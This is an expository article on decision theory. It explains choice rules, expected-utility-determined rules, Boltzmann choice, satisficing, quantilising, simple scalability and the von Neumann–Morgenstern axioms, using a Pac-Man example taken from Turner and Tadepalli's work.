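# Expected utility, symmetry and choice rules: what follows when a decision depends only on expected utilities

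## What is a choice rule, and what does it mean to relabel outcomes?

Decision theory studies how people or machines choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what will result. Its best-known recommendation is to take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. This is one choice rule among many. Others are to settle for any option that is good enough, to pick at random, or to take the worst option. In general, a choice rule is a function that takes a set of options and a list of utilities and gives the probability of choosing each option.

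Many choice rules depend only on the options' expected utilities and on how many options there are. These rules share a property that has little to do with how sensible they are. If we assign the same utilities to the outcomes in every possible arrangement, such a rule favours a suitably larger set of options over a smaller one in most of the arrangements. One small example can illustrate nearly all the definitions needed to state this exactly.

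### Outcomes, options and expected utility

An outcome is one of the basic results that a choice can bring about. There are finitely many outcomes, d in total, listed in a fixed order. The running example has three and comes from Pac-Man, the arcade game in which a player steers a character through a maze while avoiding ghosts. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reduce the game to a single choice. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can end up with a cherry or an apple. The outcomes are listed in the order ghost, cherry, apple.

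An option, which economists call a lottery, is a list x of d probabilities, one for each outcome, that sum to 1. The option that gives a cherry with probability 60% and an apple with probability 40% is x = (0, 0.6, 0.4). An option that gives a single outcome for certain, such as (0, 1, 0) for the cherry, is usually called a *degenerate lottery*. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) uses one symbol for both a prize and the lottery that is sure to give it. We can likewise say "choosing the cherry" to mean choosing the lottery that is sure to give the cherry.

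A utility vector u is a list of d numbers, again one for each outcome. The expected utility of option x is the sum of its probabilities times these numbers:

x · u = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + x_d u_d

If the ghost has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, then u = (10, 5, 0), and the 60/40 mixture of cherry and apple has expected utility 0 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) also uses lotteries over a finite set, with expected utility as a sum of products.

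The definitions allow death by ghost to have the highest utility, though this may look odd. Most contemporary decision theorists read utility as a measure of what someone prefers, and a few read it as a measure of what is objectively better, but the arithmetic is the same on both readings.

The sizes of the utilities matter, not only their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone setting out on a long walk with a 60% chance of rain has to decide whether to take an umbrella. If we list the outcomes as wet, dry but encumbered, and dry and free, then taking the umbrella is the option (0, 1, 0) and leaving it at home is (0.6, 0, 0.4). With utilities (0, 5, 10), taking it has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4. With utilities (2, 4, 8), taking it has 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Both utility vectors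 rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the better option changes. However, multiplying every entry of a utility vector by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every entry, never changes which of two options has the higher expected utility.

### Menus and choice rules

A menu C is the set of options available in one decision. In the Pac-Man example, it contains the three sure options, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). We can divide this menu into two sets, A, which contains only the ghost, and B, which contains the cherry and the apple.

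A choice rule is a function p(X | C, u) that gives the probability that the chosen option lies in the subset X of menu C when the utility vector is u. Since these are probabilities, p(C | C, u) is 1, and adding options to X can never make p(X | C, u) smaller.

- A maximiser takes an option with the highest expected utility. At u = (10, 5, 0) that is the ghost, so p(A | C, u) = 1 and p(B | C, u) = 0.
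- A uniformly random rule ignores u and gives each option in the menu the same chance: 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B.
- A rule that Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn" also ignores u, and always ends with the ghost: 1 for A and 0 for B.

An option lists the probability of each outcome once that option is chosen, while p gives the probability of choosing each option. A chooser who picks a sure cherry 60% of the time and a sure apple 40% of the time gets each fruit as often as one who always picks the lottery (0, 0.6, 0.4). But the first chooser needs both sure options on the menu, while the second needs that lottery on it.

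If u = (10, 10, 0), the ghost and the cherry are equally good, so "take the best option" does not settle which one the maximiser takes. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* describes handling such ties either by adding a tie-breaking rule or by treating the whole set of best options as the result. Turner and Tadepalli analyse both forms of maximising. Their simplest version gives the value 1 to any set that contains a best option, so at (10, 10, 0) it gives 1 to A and 1 to B, and these values are not probabilities of exclusive events. Their other version splits the probability equally among the best options, which gives 1/2 to each. From here on, "maximiser" means the version with equal splitting, because it is a choice rule in the sense just defined.

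Economists work with nearly the same object, but they start from observed choices and infer the utilities that could lie behind them. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random expected utility*, define a random choice rule as a function that assigns a probability measure over choices to every finite set of lotteries. The stochastic choice function in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) is of the same kind. Neither takes a utility vector as an input. Lim and Strzalecki, for instance, start from the share of subjects who chose one lottery over another, and work out when some probability distribution over utility vectors could have produced the shares. In p(X | C, u), by contrast, the utilities are an input, so one can hold the menu fixed, change u, and see what happens to the choice.

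### Relabelling options and utilities

A relabelling φ is a permutation of the outcomes, meaning that it sends each outcome to an outcome and never sends two to the same one. It also acts on any list of d numbers, whether probabilities or utilities, by moving the entry for outcome j to outcome φ(j).

Take the relabelling that swaps ghost and cherry and leaves the apple alone. Turner and Tadepalli represent such a move by a permutation matrix, a square grid with a 1 in row i and column j whenever φ sends j to i, and 0 everywhere else. For this swap the rows are (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying each row into u = (10, 5, 0) gives

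- ghost: 0 × 10 + 1 × 5 + 0 × 0 = 5
- cherry: 1 × 10 + 0 × 5 + 0 × 0 = 10
- apple: 0 × 10 + 0 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 0

so φu = (5, 10, 0). At u the maximiser ended with the ghost, and at φu he ends with the cherry.

The same swap turns the option x = (0, 0.6, 0.4) into φx = (0.6, 0, 0.4), a 60% chance of the ghost and a 40% chance of the apple. We can relabel the option, the utilities, both, or neither, which gives the following expected utilities.

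| Option | Utilities (10, 5, 0) | Utilities after the swap, (5, 10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% cherry, 40% apple | 3 | 6 |
| 60% ghost, 40% apple | 6 | 3 |

Relabelling only one list changes the expected utility from 3 to 6, and relabelling both brings it back to 3. Relabelling both lists in the same way never changes the expected utility, because expected utility is a sum of products, one for each outcome, and the relabelling only changes their order. So φx · φu = x · u for every option x, utility vector u and relabelling φ.

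If we relabel outcomes only in the utilities, a chooser with different tastes faces the same maze. If we relabel them only in the options, the chooser has the same tastes but faces different gambles. If we relabel them in both, the problem is the same except for the names of the outcomes.

The two entries of 6 in the table agree because a swap undoes itself. For other relabellings, moving only the utilities and moving only the option can give different expected utilities. Suppose we move the ghost's entry to the cherry, the cherry's to the apple and the apple's to the ghost. Then u becomes (0, 10, 5) and x becomes (0.4, 0, 0.6). The old option under the new utilities has expected utility 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, while the new option under the old utilities has 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. When both are moved, the expected utility is 0.6 × 5 = 3, as before.

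Relabelling a set of options means relabelling each option in it. Every relabelling leaves the Pac-Man menu unchanged, since shuffling three sure options among three outcomes gives the same three sure options. But swapping "wet" with "dry but encumbered" changes the umbrella menu, because (0, 1, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) becomes (0, 0.6, 0.4), and neither new option was on the original menu.

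### Orbits, and how often the maximiser ends with a fruit

The orbit of a utility vector is the set of all vectors that relabelling the outcomes can produce from it. The orbit of (10, 5, 0) contains six different vectors, one for each permutation of the three outcomes.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | The maximiser ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost (A) |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost (A) |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry (B) |
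| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry (B) |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple (B) |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple (B) |

The maximiser gets a fruit in four of the six cases. This would be true for any three different utilities, not just 10, 5 and 0, because the largest is assigned to each outcome in exactly two of the six arrangements, and two of the three outcomes are fruits.

When some utilities are equal, several permutations lead to the same vector and the orbit is smaller. The orbit of (10, 0, 0) has three members, and the maximiser ends with a fruit in two of them. The orbit of (10, 10, 0) also has three. At (0, 10, 10) the maximiser is certain to end with a fruit. At the other two vectors the ghost ties with one of the fruits, so A and B each get probability 1/2. Turner and Tadepalli compare only the vectors at which one set is strictly more probable than the other, so in this orbit one vector favours the fruits and none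 favours the ghost. Listing a whole orbit soon becomes impractical, since ten outcomes with ten different utilities have an orbit of 3,628,800 vectors.

We can ask what a choice rule does at a fixed utility vector, or what it does across an orbit. At (10, 5, 0), the maximiser always goes to the ghost, and the other five rows of the table are irrelevant to him. Across the orbit, the maximising rule favours fruit at four vectors and the ghost at two. This count describes the rule together with the menu, not any particular chooser, who has one utility vector and acts on it. The distinction makes no difference for rules that ignore u. The uniformly random rule favours B at all six vectors, and the stubborn rule favours A at all six.

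In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues studied artificial agents that maximise reward and raised the question about orbits only for optimal choice. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended it to many other rules, including ones that minimise expected utility or settle for an option above some threshold.

In the earlier paper, Turner and colleagues also explain why one would count over orbits. The natural way to find out what optimal choosers "tend" to do is to put a probability distribution on their utility vectors, but then the answer depends entirely on the distribution. The ghost is certain to be chosen if all the weight is on (10, 5, 0), and the cherry if it is all on (5, 10, 0). Turner and colleagues instead count each member of an orbit equally, and claim a tendency only when the opposite choice never has a majority in the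 orbit, whatever vector or distribution one starts from. They note in a footnote that people may in practice be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others.

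## What makes a choice rule depend on expected utility alone?

An expected-utility maximiser choosing between a sure cherry and a gamble needs to know only the expected utility of each. The names of the outcomes and the way the gamble spreads probability over them make no further difference. Turner and Tadepalli call a rule EU-determined, where EU stands for expected utility, if its choices always depend only on the expected utilities of the options. Maximising expected utility is one such rule, but so are minimising it and many rules that nobody would want to follow.

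To get two quite different options with the same expected utility, we can add a coin flip between the ghost and the apple, written (0.5, 0, 0.5), as a fourth option on the Pac-Man menu. At u = (10, 5, 0), the sure ghost has expected utility 10, the sure cherry 5 and the sure apple 0. The coin flip has 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as the cherry.

### The definition

Write V(X) for the collection of expected utilities, at u, of the options in X, with repeated values kept. Write |X| for the number of options in X. Applied to a choice rule, Turner and Tadepalli's definition (A.12 in their appendix) is that p is EU-determined if there is a family of functions g, one for each pair of sizes, such that

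p(X | C, u) = g_{|X|,|C|}(V(X), V(C))

for every menu C, every subset X and every utility vector u.

The 2022 definition is more general. It covers functions of any number of sets of options, and the result can be any real number, not only a probability. For example, the gap between the best expected utility in one set and the best in another is EU-determined. The definition also lets g use every expected utility in each set, while the corresponding lemma in the 2021 paper on optimal policies covered only functions of the highest one in each set.

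A collection that ignores order but keeps repetitions is a *multiset*. The four options above give the multiset 10, 5, 5, 0. An ordinary set would be {10, 5, 0}, which doesn't show that two options have the value 5. Some rules depend on how many options share a value. For example, on the three sure options, the maximiser goes to the ghost with probability 1/2 at (10, 10, 0), where the cherry is just as good, and with probability 1 at (10, 0, 0). The multisets of expected utilities differ, but the set is {10, 0} in both cases, so no function of the set could give both probabilities.

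For finite menus, the index on g adds no information, because the size of the menu can be found by counting the entries in the multiset. A single function that began by counting them could replace the whole family. The index just makes explicit that g may work differently at different sizes. For example, a rule that maximises over three options and minimises over four is EU-determined. Offered the three sure options at (10, 5, 0), it selects the ghost. When the coin flip is added, it selects the apple, although the flip is neither the best option nor the worst. This would be strange behaviour in a person, but the definition allows it. The definition also allows a rule that selects the second-best option, or one that selects the best option when the expected utilities add up to more than 15 and the worst otherwise.

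The definition excludes any use of other information, such as what the outcomes are called, how risky an option is, or which option comes first on the menu. The same family g must also apply to every menu and every utility vector, so two decisions with the same expected utilities must get the same choice probabilities. In the umbrella example with utilities (0, 5, 10), taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4. If an EU-determined rule takes the umbrella with probability 0.7, it must also choose the better option with probability 0.7 from every other two-option menu with expected utilities 5 and 4, whatever the menu is about. Relabelling the options and the utilities together therefore never changes the probabilities of such a rule.

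### Equal expected utility means equal probability

Suppose that x and y are two options in the menu C, and that both have expected utility v. Compare the sets {x} and {y}. Each contains one option, so the index is (1, |C|) in both cases. The only expected utility in each set is v, and the menu is the same. So g receives the same inputs both times, and

p({x} | C, u) = g_{1,|C|}(v, V(C)) = p({y} | C, u).

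Two options with the same expected utility on the same menu are therefore equally likely to be chosen. The probability of choosing x depends only on its own expected utility and on all the expected utilities in the menu, so we can write it as a weight, w(x · u, V(C)). The chooser ends up with exactly one option, so the probability of choosing from a larger set X is the sum of the weights of its members:

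p(X | C, u) = the sum of w(x · u, V(C)) over all x in X.

The converse also holds. If a function w is never negative and its values add up to 1 over the menu, then the sum above depends only on the values in V(X) and V(C), so it defines an EU-determined choice rule. So a choice rule is EU-determined exactly when we can write it with weights of this kind. Such a rule may divide the probability among the *levels* of expected utility in any way, but it has to share each level's portion equally among the options at that level. In the example menu, the levels are 10, 5 and 0, and the cherry and the coin flip each get half of the probability assigned to level 5.

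The last step relies on p being a probability. One version of maximising gives 1 to any set that contains a best option. It satisfies Turner and Tadepalli's definition but does not have this additive form, because two options tied for best get 1 each and also 1 together, whereas adding their values would give 2.

The cherry is safe, but the coin flip gives either the best outcome or the worst. An EU-determined rule can reflect someone's dislike of risk only through the utilities. If Pac-Man would rather have the cherry than a gamble on the other two outcomes, we can give the cherry a utility of 7, which is higher than the flip's expected utility of 5. But when two options have the same expected utility, the rule cannot favor one because it is safer.

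### Six rules and their weights

In the formulas below, v is the expected utility of the option in question and V is the multiset of expected utilities for the whole menu. The computed choices all use the four-option menu at (10, 5, 0), so V is 10, 5, 5, 0.

A maximiser who breaks ties at random gives weight 1/m to each of the m options with the highest value in V, and 0 to the rest. Here only the ghost has the highest expected utility, 10, so its weight is 1. A minimiser does the same with the lowest value, and so gives weight 1 to the apple. Turner and Tadepalli point out that minimising u is the same as maximising −u.

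Boltzmann choice, which statisticians know as the logit or softmax rule, makes better options more likely without making them certain. It has a parameter T > 0, the *temperature*, and the weight is

w(v, V) = e^(v/T) divided by the sum of e^(v′/T) over all v′ in V.

With T = 5, the numerators are e² ≈ 7.39 for the ghost, e ≈ 2.72 each for the cherry and the flip, and 1 for the apple. They sum to about 13.83, so the ghost has probability 7.39/13.83 ≈ 0.534. This probability rises to about 0.987 at T = 1 and falls to about 0.263 at T = 100, slightly above the 0.25 of a random pick.

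Turner and Tadepalli write this rule in two ways. Their definition and their proof divide the expected utility by T, but an example just after the definition of EU-determined functions multiplies it by T. This looks like a slip, and we will divide. Both versions are EU-determined, but a high T means nearly random choice if we divide and nearly perfect maximising if we multiply.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) multiplies expected utilities by a sensitivity α, which corresponds to 1/T, where T is the temperature. It proves that multiplying every utility by a positive number a and adding a constant b has the same effect on the choice probabilities as multiplying α by a. The constant cancels because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator of each probability by the same factor. For example, utilities of (20, 10, 0) at temperature 10 give the same choice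 probabilities as (10, 5, 0) at temperature 5. An observer who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell strong preferences from high sensitivity. To give α a fixed meaning, the paper sets the lowest utility to 0 and the highest to 1. The logarithm of the ratio between two options' probabilities then equals α times the difference in their expected utilities on that scale.

Another way to optimise weakly is to sample. Under *best of k*, the chooser draws k times from the menu, each time with equal chances for all the options, and takes the best of what he has drawn. The same option can come up more than once, and ties among the options drawn are broken at random. With k = 2 there are 16 equally likely pairs of draws. The ghost appears in 7 of them and wins each time. The apple wins only if it comes up twice, which is 1 pair. In the other 8 the best value drawn is 5, and by symmetry the cherry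 and the flip get 4 each. In general, let L be the fraction of the menu with expected utility at most v, let K be the fraction strictly below v, and let m be the number of options at exactly v. The best draw is at most v with probability L^k and strictly below v with probability K^k, so

w(v, V) = (L^k − K^k)/m.

For the ghost this is 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, as before. The formula shows that this rule is a function of expected utilities, though Turner and Tadepalli do not write it as one and handle it with a separate symmetry argument.

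A satisficer picks at random among the options that are good enough, an idea from a 1956 paper by Herbert Simon. If m options have an expected utility of at least t, each of them gets weight 1/m and the others get 0. With t = 4, the ghost, the cherry and the flip get 1/3 each. With t = 11, no option is good enough, and Turner and Tadepalli set every value to 0. Their theorem still holds, but this isn't a choice rule, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. If the satisficer instead picks at random from the whole menu when no option reaches t, we get a choice rule that still depends only on the expected utilities.

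The last of the six is *quantilising*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The chooser starts from a base distribution over the menu, ranks the options by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base probability, and draws from what is left. Suppose the base is uniform and q = 0.5. Each of the four options has base probability 1/4. The top half consists of the ghost's 1/4 and another 1/4 from level 5, where two options are tied. Dividing by q, the ghost gets 1/2 and the cherry and the flip get 1/4 each. To write this as a weight when q is below 1, let M be the lowest number such that at most a fraction q of the menu has expected utility above M. If S options lie above M and m lie exactly at M, then

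- w(v, V) = 1/(q|C|) if v is above M
- w(v, V) = (1 − S/(q|C|))/m if v equals M
- w(v, V) = 0 if v is below M.

With q = 1, every option gets probability 1/|C|. Turner and Tadepalli note that earlier definitions of quantilising needed an arbitrary tie-break at the cut-off. Their definition avoids this by dividing the remaining probability in proportion to the base probabilities. Without that change, the rule could treat the cherry and the flip differently, and so would not be EU-determined. A non-uniform base can have the same effect.

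| Rule | Ghost (10) | Cherry (5) | Coin flip (5) | Apple (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boltzmann, T = 5 | 0.534 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.072 |
| Best of 2 draws | 0.438 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Satisficing, t = 4 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Quantilising, q = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Several of these rules coincide or converge at extreme parameter values. Best of k with k = 1, quantilising with q = 1 and satisficing with a very low threshold all choose uniformly at random. Best of k approaches maximising as k grows, as does Boltzmann choice as T approaches 0. Quantilising is the same as maximising when q is at most 1/|C|.

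The rules differ in how much numerical information they use. Maximising, minimising, best of k and quantilising use only the ranking of the expected utilities, including ties. If the four values were 100, 2, 2 and 1, their rows in the table would not change. Boltzmann choice uses the differences between the values, and satisficing uses their absolute levels. If we add 5 to every utility, the Boltzmann row stays the same, but the apple now has expected utility 5, passes the threshold of 4, and is chosen with probability 1/4, like every other option. This is awkward if utilities only measure preferences, because adding a constant to all of them then changes only the notation, yet a satisficer with a fixed threshold can choose differently. The definition allows this because it takes u as a given list of numbers.

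### Breaking ties by name

A maximiser who breaks ties alphabetically always takes a best option, but his rule is not EU-determined. On the three sure options at (10, 5, 0), he behaves like the maximiser in the table. At (10, 10, 0), "cherry" comes before "ghost", so he takes the cherry with probability 1 and the ghost with probability 0, although both have expected utility 10. If the rule were EU-determined, the same function g_{1,3}, given the value 10 and the menu 10, 10, 0, would have to return both 1 and 0.

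A more sensible tie-breaker than alphabetical order fails in the same way. Suppose the menu at (10, 5, 0) contains only the cherry, the coin flip and the apple, and a cautious maximiser takes the cherry because it is as good as the flip and less risky. He gives the cherry and the flip different probabilities, although both have expected utility 5. Any rule that always picks a single option must break the definition somewhere, because it has to pick one even when all the options on the menu have the same expected utility. Many computer programs follow such a rule, including those that keep the first maximum they find when scanning a list and so break ties by position in the list.

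Alphabetical maximising violates the definition only when options tie for first place. When one option is strictly best, it gives the same probabilities as random tie-breaking. The always-ghost rule from the Pac-Man example is further from the definition, because it violates it even without ties. It gives probability 1 to an option with expected utility 10 at (10, 5, 0) and to one with expected utility 5 at (5, 10, 0), although the three sure options have the values 10, 5 and 0 both times.

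### Simple scalability, the older idea

Psychologists had a similar idea, called *simple scalability*. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, credits it to Krantz (1964). Under simple scalability, every option has a place on a one-dimensional scale, and the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on their two places. Logit and probit, two standard statistical models of choice, have this property.

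In 1972, fifty years before Turner and Tadepalli's definition, Amos Tversky gave a version for menus of any size, with a function F for each size. The probability of choosing option x from a menu is F applied to the scale value of x and the scale values of the other options. F must strictly increase in the value of x and strictly decrease in each of the other values, except where the probability is 0 or 1.

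Tversky also found an equivalent condition that can be stated without a scale, which he called *order independence*. Suppose x and y are both on a menu A, and a set B contains an option z but neither x nor y. Then x is at least as likely as y to be chosen from A exactly when z is no more likely to be chosen from B with x added than from B with y added. (Again there are exceptions for probabilities of 0 and 1.) Loosely, the option that does better in one menu must be the stronger rival in every other. Under Boltzmann choice at T = 5, for example, the ghost is more likely to be chosen than the cherry when the two compete. The apple has a probability of about 0.12 against the ghost and about 0.27 against the cherry, so the ghost is also the stronger rival.

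Because order independence refers only to choice probabilities, researchers can test it on data, and some data violate it. Si discusses an experiment by Clithero in which people chose between snacks. KitKat beat M&M's in 84% of choices, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks in 58%, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks in 61%. Since M&M's beat Fruit Snacks more often than not, order independence implies that KitKat should do worse against M&M's than against Fruit Snacks, but it did much better. Si shows that this can happen even if everyone always chooses their favourite. The percentages match exactly if 58% of people rank the snacks KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks; 23% rank them Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's; 16% rank them Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% rank them KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's.

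A single EU-determined rule could produce the same figures without any mixture of people. Let the sure snacks have utilities 3, 2 and 1. The rule must then give weight 0.84 to the value 3 on the menu 3, 2, weight 0.58 to the value 2 on the menu 2, 1, and weight 0.61 to the value 3 on the menu 3, 1. Nothing in the definition connects these three numbers. More generally, if u is fixed and the options' expected utilities all differ, *any* choice probabilities are compatible with the definition, because each menu has its own multiset of values. So if one person with fixed tastes chooses among options that never tie, those choices cannot show that the person's rule violates the definition. The definition constrains choices only when options tie, or when we compare choices across different utility vectors or across menus with the same values.

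Simple scalability is much more demanding because it requires choice probabilities to move in a particular direction as expected utilities change. Under Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 definition, an option's probability may rise with its own expected utility, fall with it, or change irregularly. Among the six rules, only Boltzmann choice fully satisfies Tversky's version. Best of k, satisficing and quantilising never lower an option's probability when its expected utility rises, but they respond in steps. If the apple's expected utility were 1 instead of 0 and the other three values stayed the same, none of their rows in the table would change. Minimising has the wrong direction. Maximising has the right one but fails at ties. When two options share first place with probability 1/2 each, a slight improvement in a worse option should lower their probabilities, but it does not.

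In another respect the 2022 definition is stricter, so neither condition implies the other. Simple scalability allows any scale that gives each option a number, whereas an EU-determined rule has to use expected utility, x · u. Aczél, Gilányi and colleagues, in *Consistent Aggregation of Simply Scalable Families of Choice Probabilities*, apply simple scalability to models in which every option has two or more scale values, and the probabilities may depend on any combination of them, with no formula fixed in advance. A pessimist might score each option by its worst possible outcome and then apply the Boltzmann formula to the scores. At (10, 5, 0) the cherry scores 5 and the coin flip scores 0, so the cherry is more likely to be chosen. This rule is simply scalable, but it is not EU-determined, because the two options have the same expected utility but different probabilities.

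The loss of direction matters if we want to know how well a chooser does. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) considers people who misjudge the utility of each action by independent random errors, all from the same distribution. Better actions are then more likely to be chosen, an ordering the paper calls simple scalability, so people on average do at least as well as they would by picking at random. Five of our six rules satisfy this ordering, though not always strictly, and so also do at least as well as random choice. A random pick from the four-option menu gives an average expected utility of 5. Maximising gives 10, quantilising 7.5, Boltzmann choice about 7.3, best of two draws about 6.9 and satisficing about 6.7. The sixth rule, minimising, is also EU-determined but gives 0.

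## Which of these rules amount to maximising some expected utility?

Minimising u is the same as maximising −u, so someone who sees only a minimiser's choices could take them for those of a maximiser with unusual preferences. A rule can therefore fail to maximise the utilities it receives as input but still maximise different ones.

We can test any EU-determined rule by holding u fixed, varying the menu, and looking for a utility vector v whose expected utility the rule maximises on every menu. The same v must work for every menu, because almost any single choice is best under some utilities. The options the rule chooses must also have strictly higher expected utility under v than those it rejects. Otherwise v = (0, 0, 0), under which every option is best, would fit every rule.

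### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences over lotteries come from expected utility. Their theorem is about comparisons of the form "x is at least as good as y", not choices from menus. It relies on mixtures of lotteries, where mixing x and y with weight λ on x gives the lottery λx + (1 − λ)y. For example, mixing the sure ghost and the sure apple half and half gives the coin flip (0.5, 0, 0.5).

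The theorem has four axioms, which Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, writes out in full. Apart from one correction to continuity, they are:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- Continuity: if x is strictly better than y, and y strictly better than z, then some mixture of x and z is better than y and some other mixture of them is worse than y.
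- Independence: if x is better than y, then mixing both with the same lottery z, in the same proportion, leaves the first mixture better than the second. If x and y are equally good, so are the two mixtures.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility vector v such that x is at least as good as y exactly when x · v ≥ y · v. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, v is unique up to multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

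Expected utility satisfies the axioms, as is easy to check. For the converse, we build v one outcome at a time. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome j in between, continuity guarantees a probability v_j at which the chooser is indifferent between j and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability v_j and the worst otherwise. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a lottery x by its gamble without making the lottery better or worse. The result is a lottery over only the best and worst outcomes, which gives the best with probability x₁v₁ + … + x_d v_d, the expected utility of x. A higher chance of the best outcome is always better, so the chooser ranks lotteries by expected utility.

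The continuity axiom needs the word "strictly". Li, who checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean, states the axiom in a form that also covers y = x. This version would require some mixture of x with the worse lottery z to be better than x itself, which never happens under expected utility. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) lists three correct versions of the axiom, any of which gives the same theorem when combined with the other axioms.

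The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness, since people may have no view about how some options compare. This is less of an issue for a choice rule, which has to choose something from every pair of options and so yields a comparison even if the chooser has no opinion.

The theorem also doesn't determine the chooser's mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several philosophers who object that being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one. For example, the minimiser's choices don't show whether his utilities are u or −u.

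### From choices to preferences

To apply the theorem to a rule that takes exactly one option from every menu, we can read "x is better than y" as "the rule takes x from the menu {x, y}". This is useful only if choices from larger menus agree with choices from pairs. For them to agree, an option the rule takes from a menu must also be the one it takes from any smaller menu that contains that option. Economists call this condition *contraction consistency*, or Sen's property α.

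Contraction consistency also implies transitivity. Suppose the rule chooses x over y and y over z. It cannot choose y from all three, because it would then have to choose y over x. It cannot choose z either, because it would then have to choose z over y. So it chooses x from all three, and therefore chooses x over z.

A rule that picks the second-best option breaks the condition. At u = (10, 5, 0) it takes the cherry from the three sure options. If we remove the ghost, the values left are 5 and 0, and the rule takes the apple. No vector v fits both choices, because the first requires v to rank the cherry above the apple and the second requires the reverse. The rule that maximises over three options and minimises over four fails in the same way, because removing the coin flip changes its choice from the apple to the ghost.

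Satisficing passes this test but violates independence. Suppose the chooser treats all options with expected utility at least 3 as equally good, and all others as equally bad. An option that reaches 3 does so on every menu, so removing other options never makes it unacceptable. The preferences are also complete and transitive, with just two levels. But at (10, 5, 0) the sure ghost and the sure cherry both reach 3, so they count as equally good. If we mix each half and half with the apple, the expected utilities become 5 and 2.5, and only the first reaches 3. Any v that made the ghost and the cherry equally good would also make the two mixtures equally good, so satisficing doesn't maximise any expected utility either.

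The discussion so far concerns whether a rule maximises *some* expected utility. Lahiri (2020), in *Extended Choice Functionals*, examines what singles out maximising the given u, for rules that, like ours, take utilities as an input. The set of alternatives is fixed, each alternative has a utility in each of three or more possible states of the world, and the states have probabilities. Lahiri proves that a rule satisfies six conditions if and only if it chooses exactly the alternatives with the highest expected utility.

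Three of the six conditions rule out the choosers just described. Under the first, the chooser never takes an alternative that is worse than another in every state, which excludes the minimiser. The second is a counterpart of contraction consistency that varies the utilities instead of the menu. If the chooser takes x and leaves y, changing the utilities of other alternatives must not make him take y. The second-best rule violates this because it switches from the cherry to the apple when the ghost's utility drops from 10 to −5. Under the third, when all states are equally likely, adding the same amount to every alternative's utility in a state does not change the choice. A satisficer with a fixed threshold violates this.

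Two of the remaining conditions are mild. One concerns alternatives with identical utilities, and the other concerns swapping equally likely states. The last condition mainly handles unequal probabilities. It lets us multiply each utility by the probability of its state, and then treat all the states as equally likely, without affecting the choice. Lahiri calls it a fairly strong assumption, and it comes close to assuming that probabilities and utilities combine by multiplication.

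### Drawing the utilities at random

A rule that chooses at random doesn't maximise a single v, but it could maximise a new v for each decision, drawn from the same distribution every time. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Random expected utility* shows that choice probabilities can arise in this way if and only if the rule satisfies four conditions.

- Monotonicity: adding options to a menu never raises the probability of an option that was already on it.
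- Linearity: mixing every option on a menu with the same lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.
- Extremeness: an option that is a mixture of other options on the menu has probability 0.
- Mixture continuity: if we mix every option of one menu with every option of another, with weight λ on the first menu, the choice probabilities vary continuously with λ.

Monotonicity is the random version of contraction consistency, and linearity is the random version of independence. Extremeness is new, and it holds because a mixture's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of the options mixed, so it can't exceed all of them. So whatever v the chooser draws, something else on the menu is at least as good as the mixture.

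For an option x on a menu C, the proof uses the set N(C, x) of all utility vectors v under which x is a best option. If a chooser draws v at random and ties have probability 0, the probability of taking x is the probability that v lies in N(C, x). Adding options never enlarges this set, and mixing every option with the same lottery leaves it unchanged. So a random maximiser satisfies monotonicity and linearity, and a similar argument gives mixture continuity.

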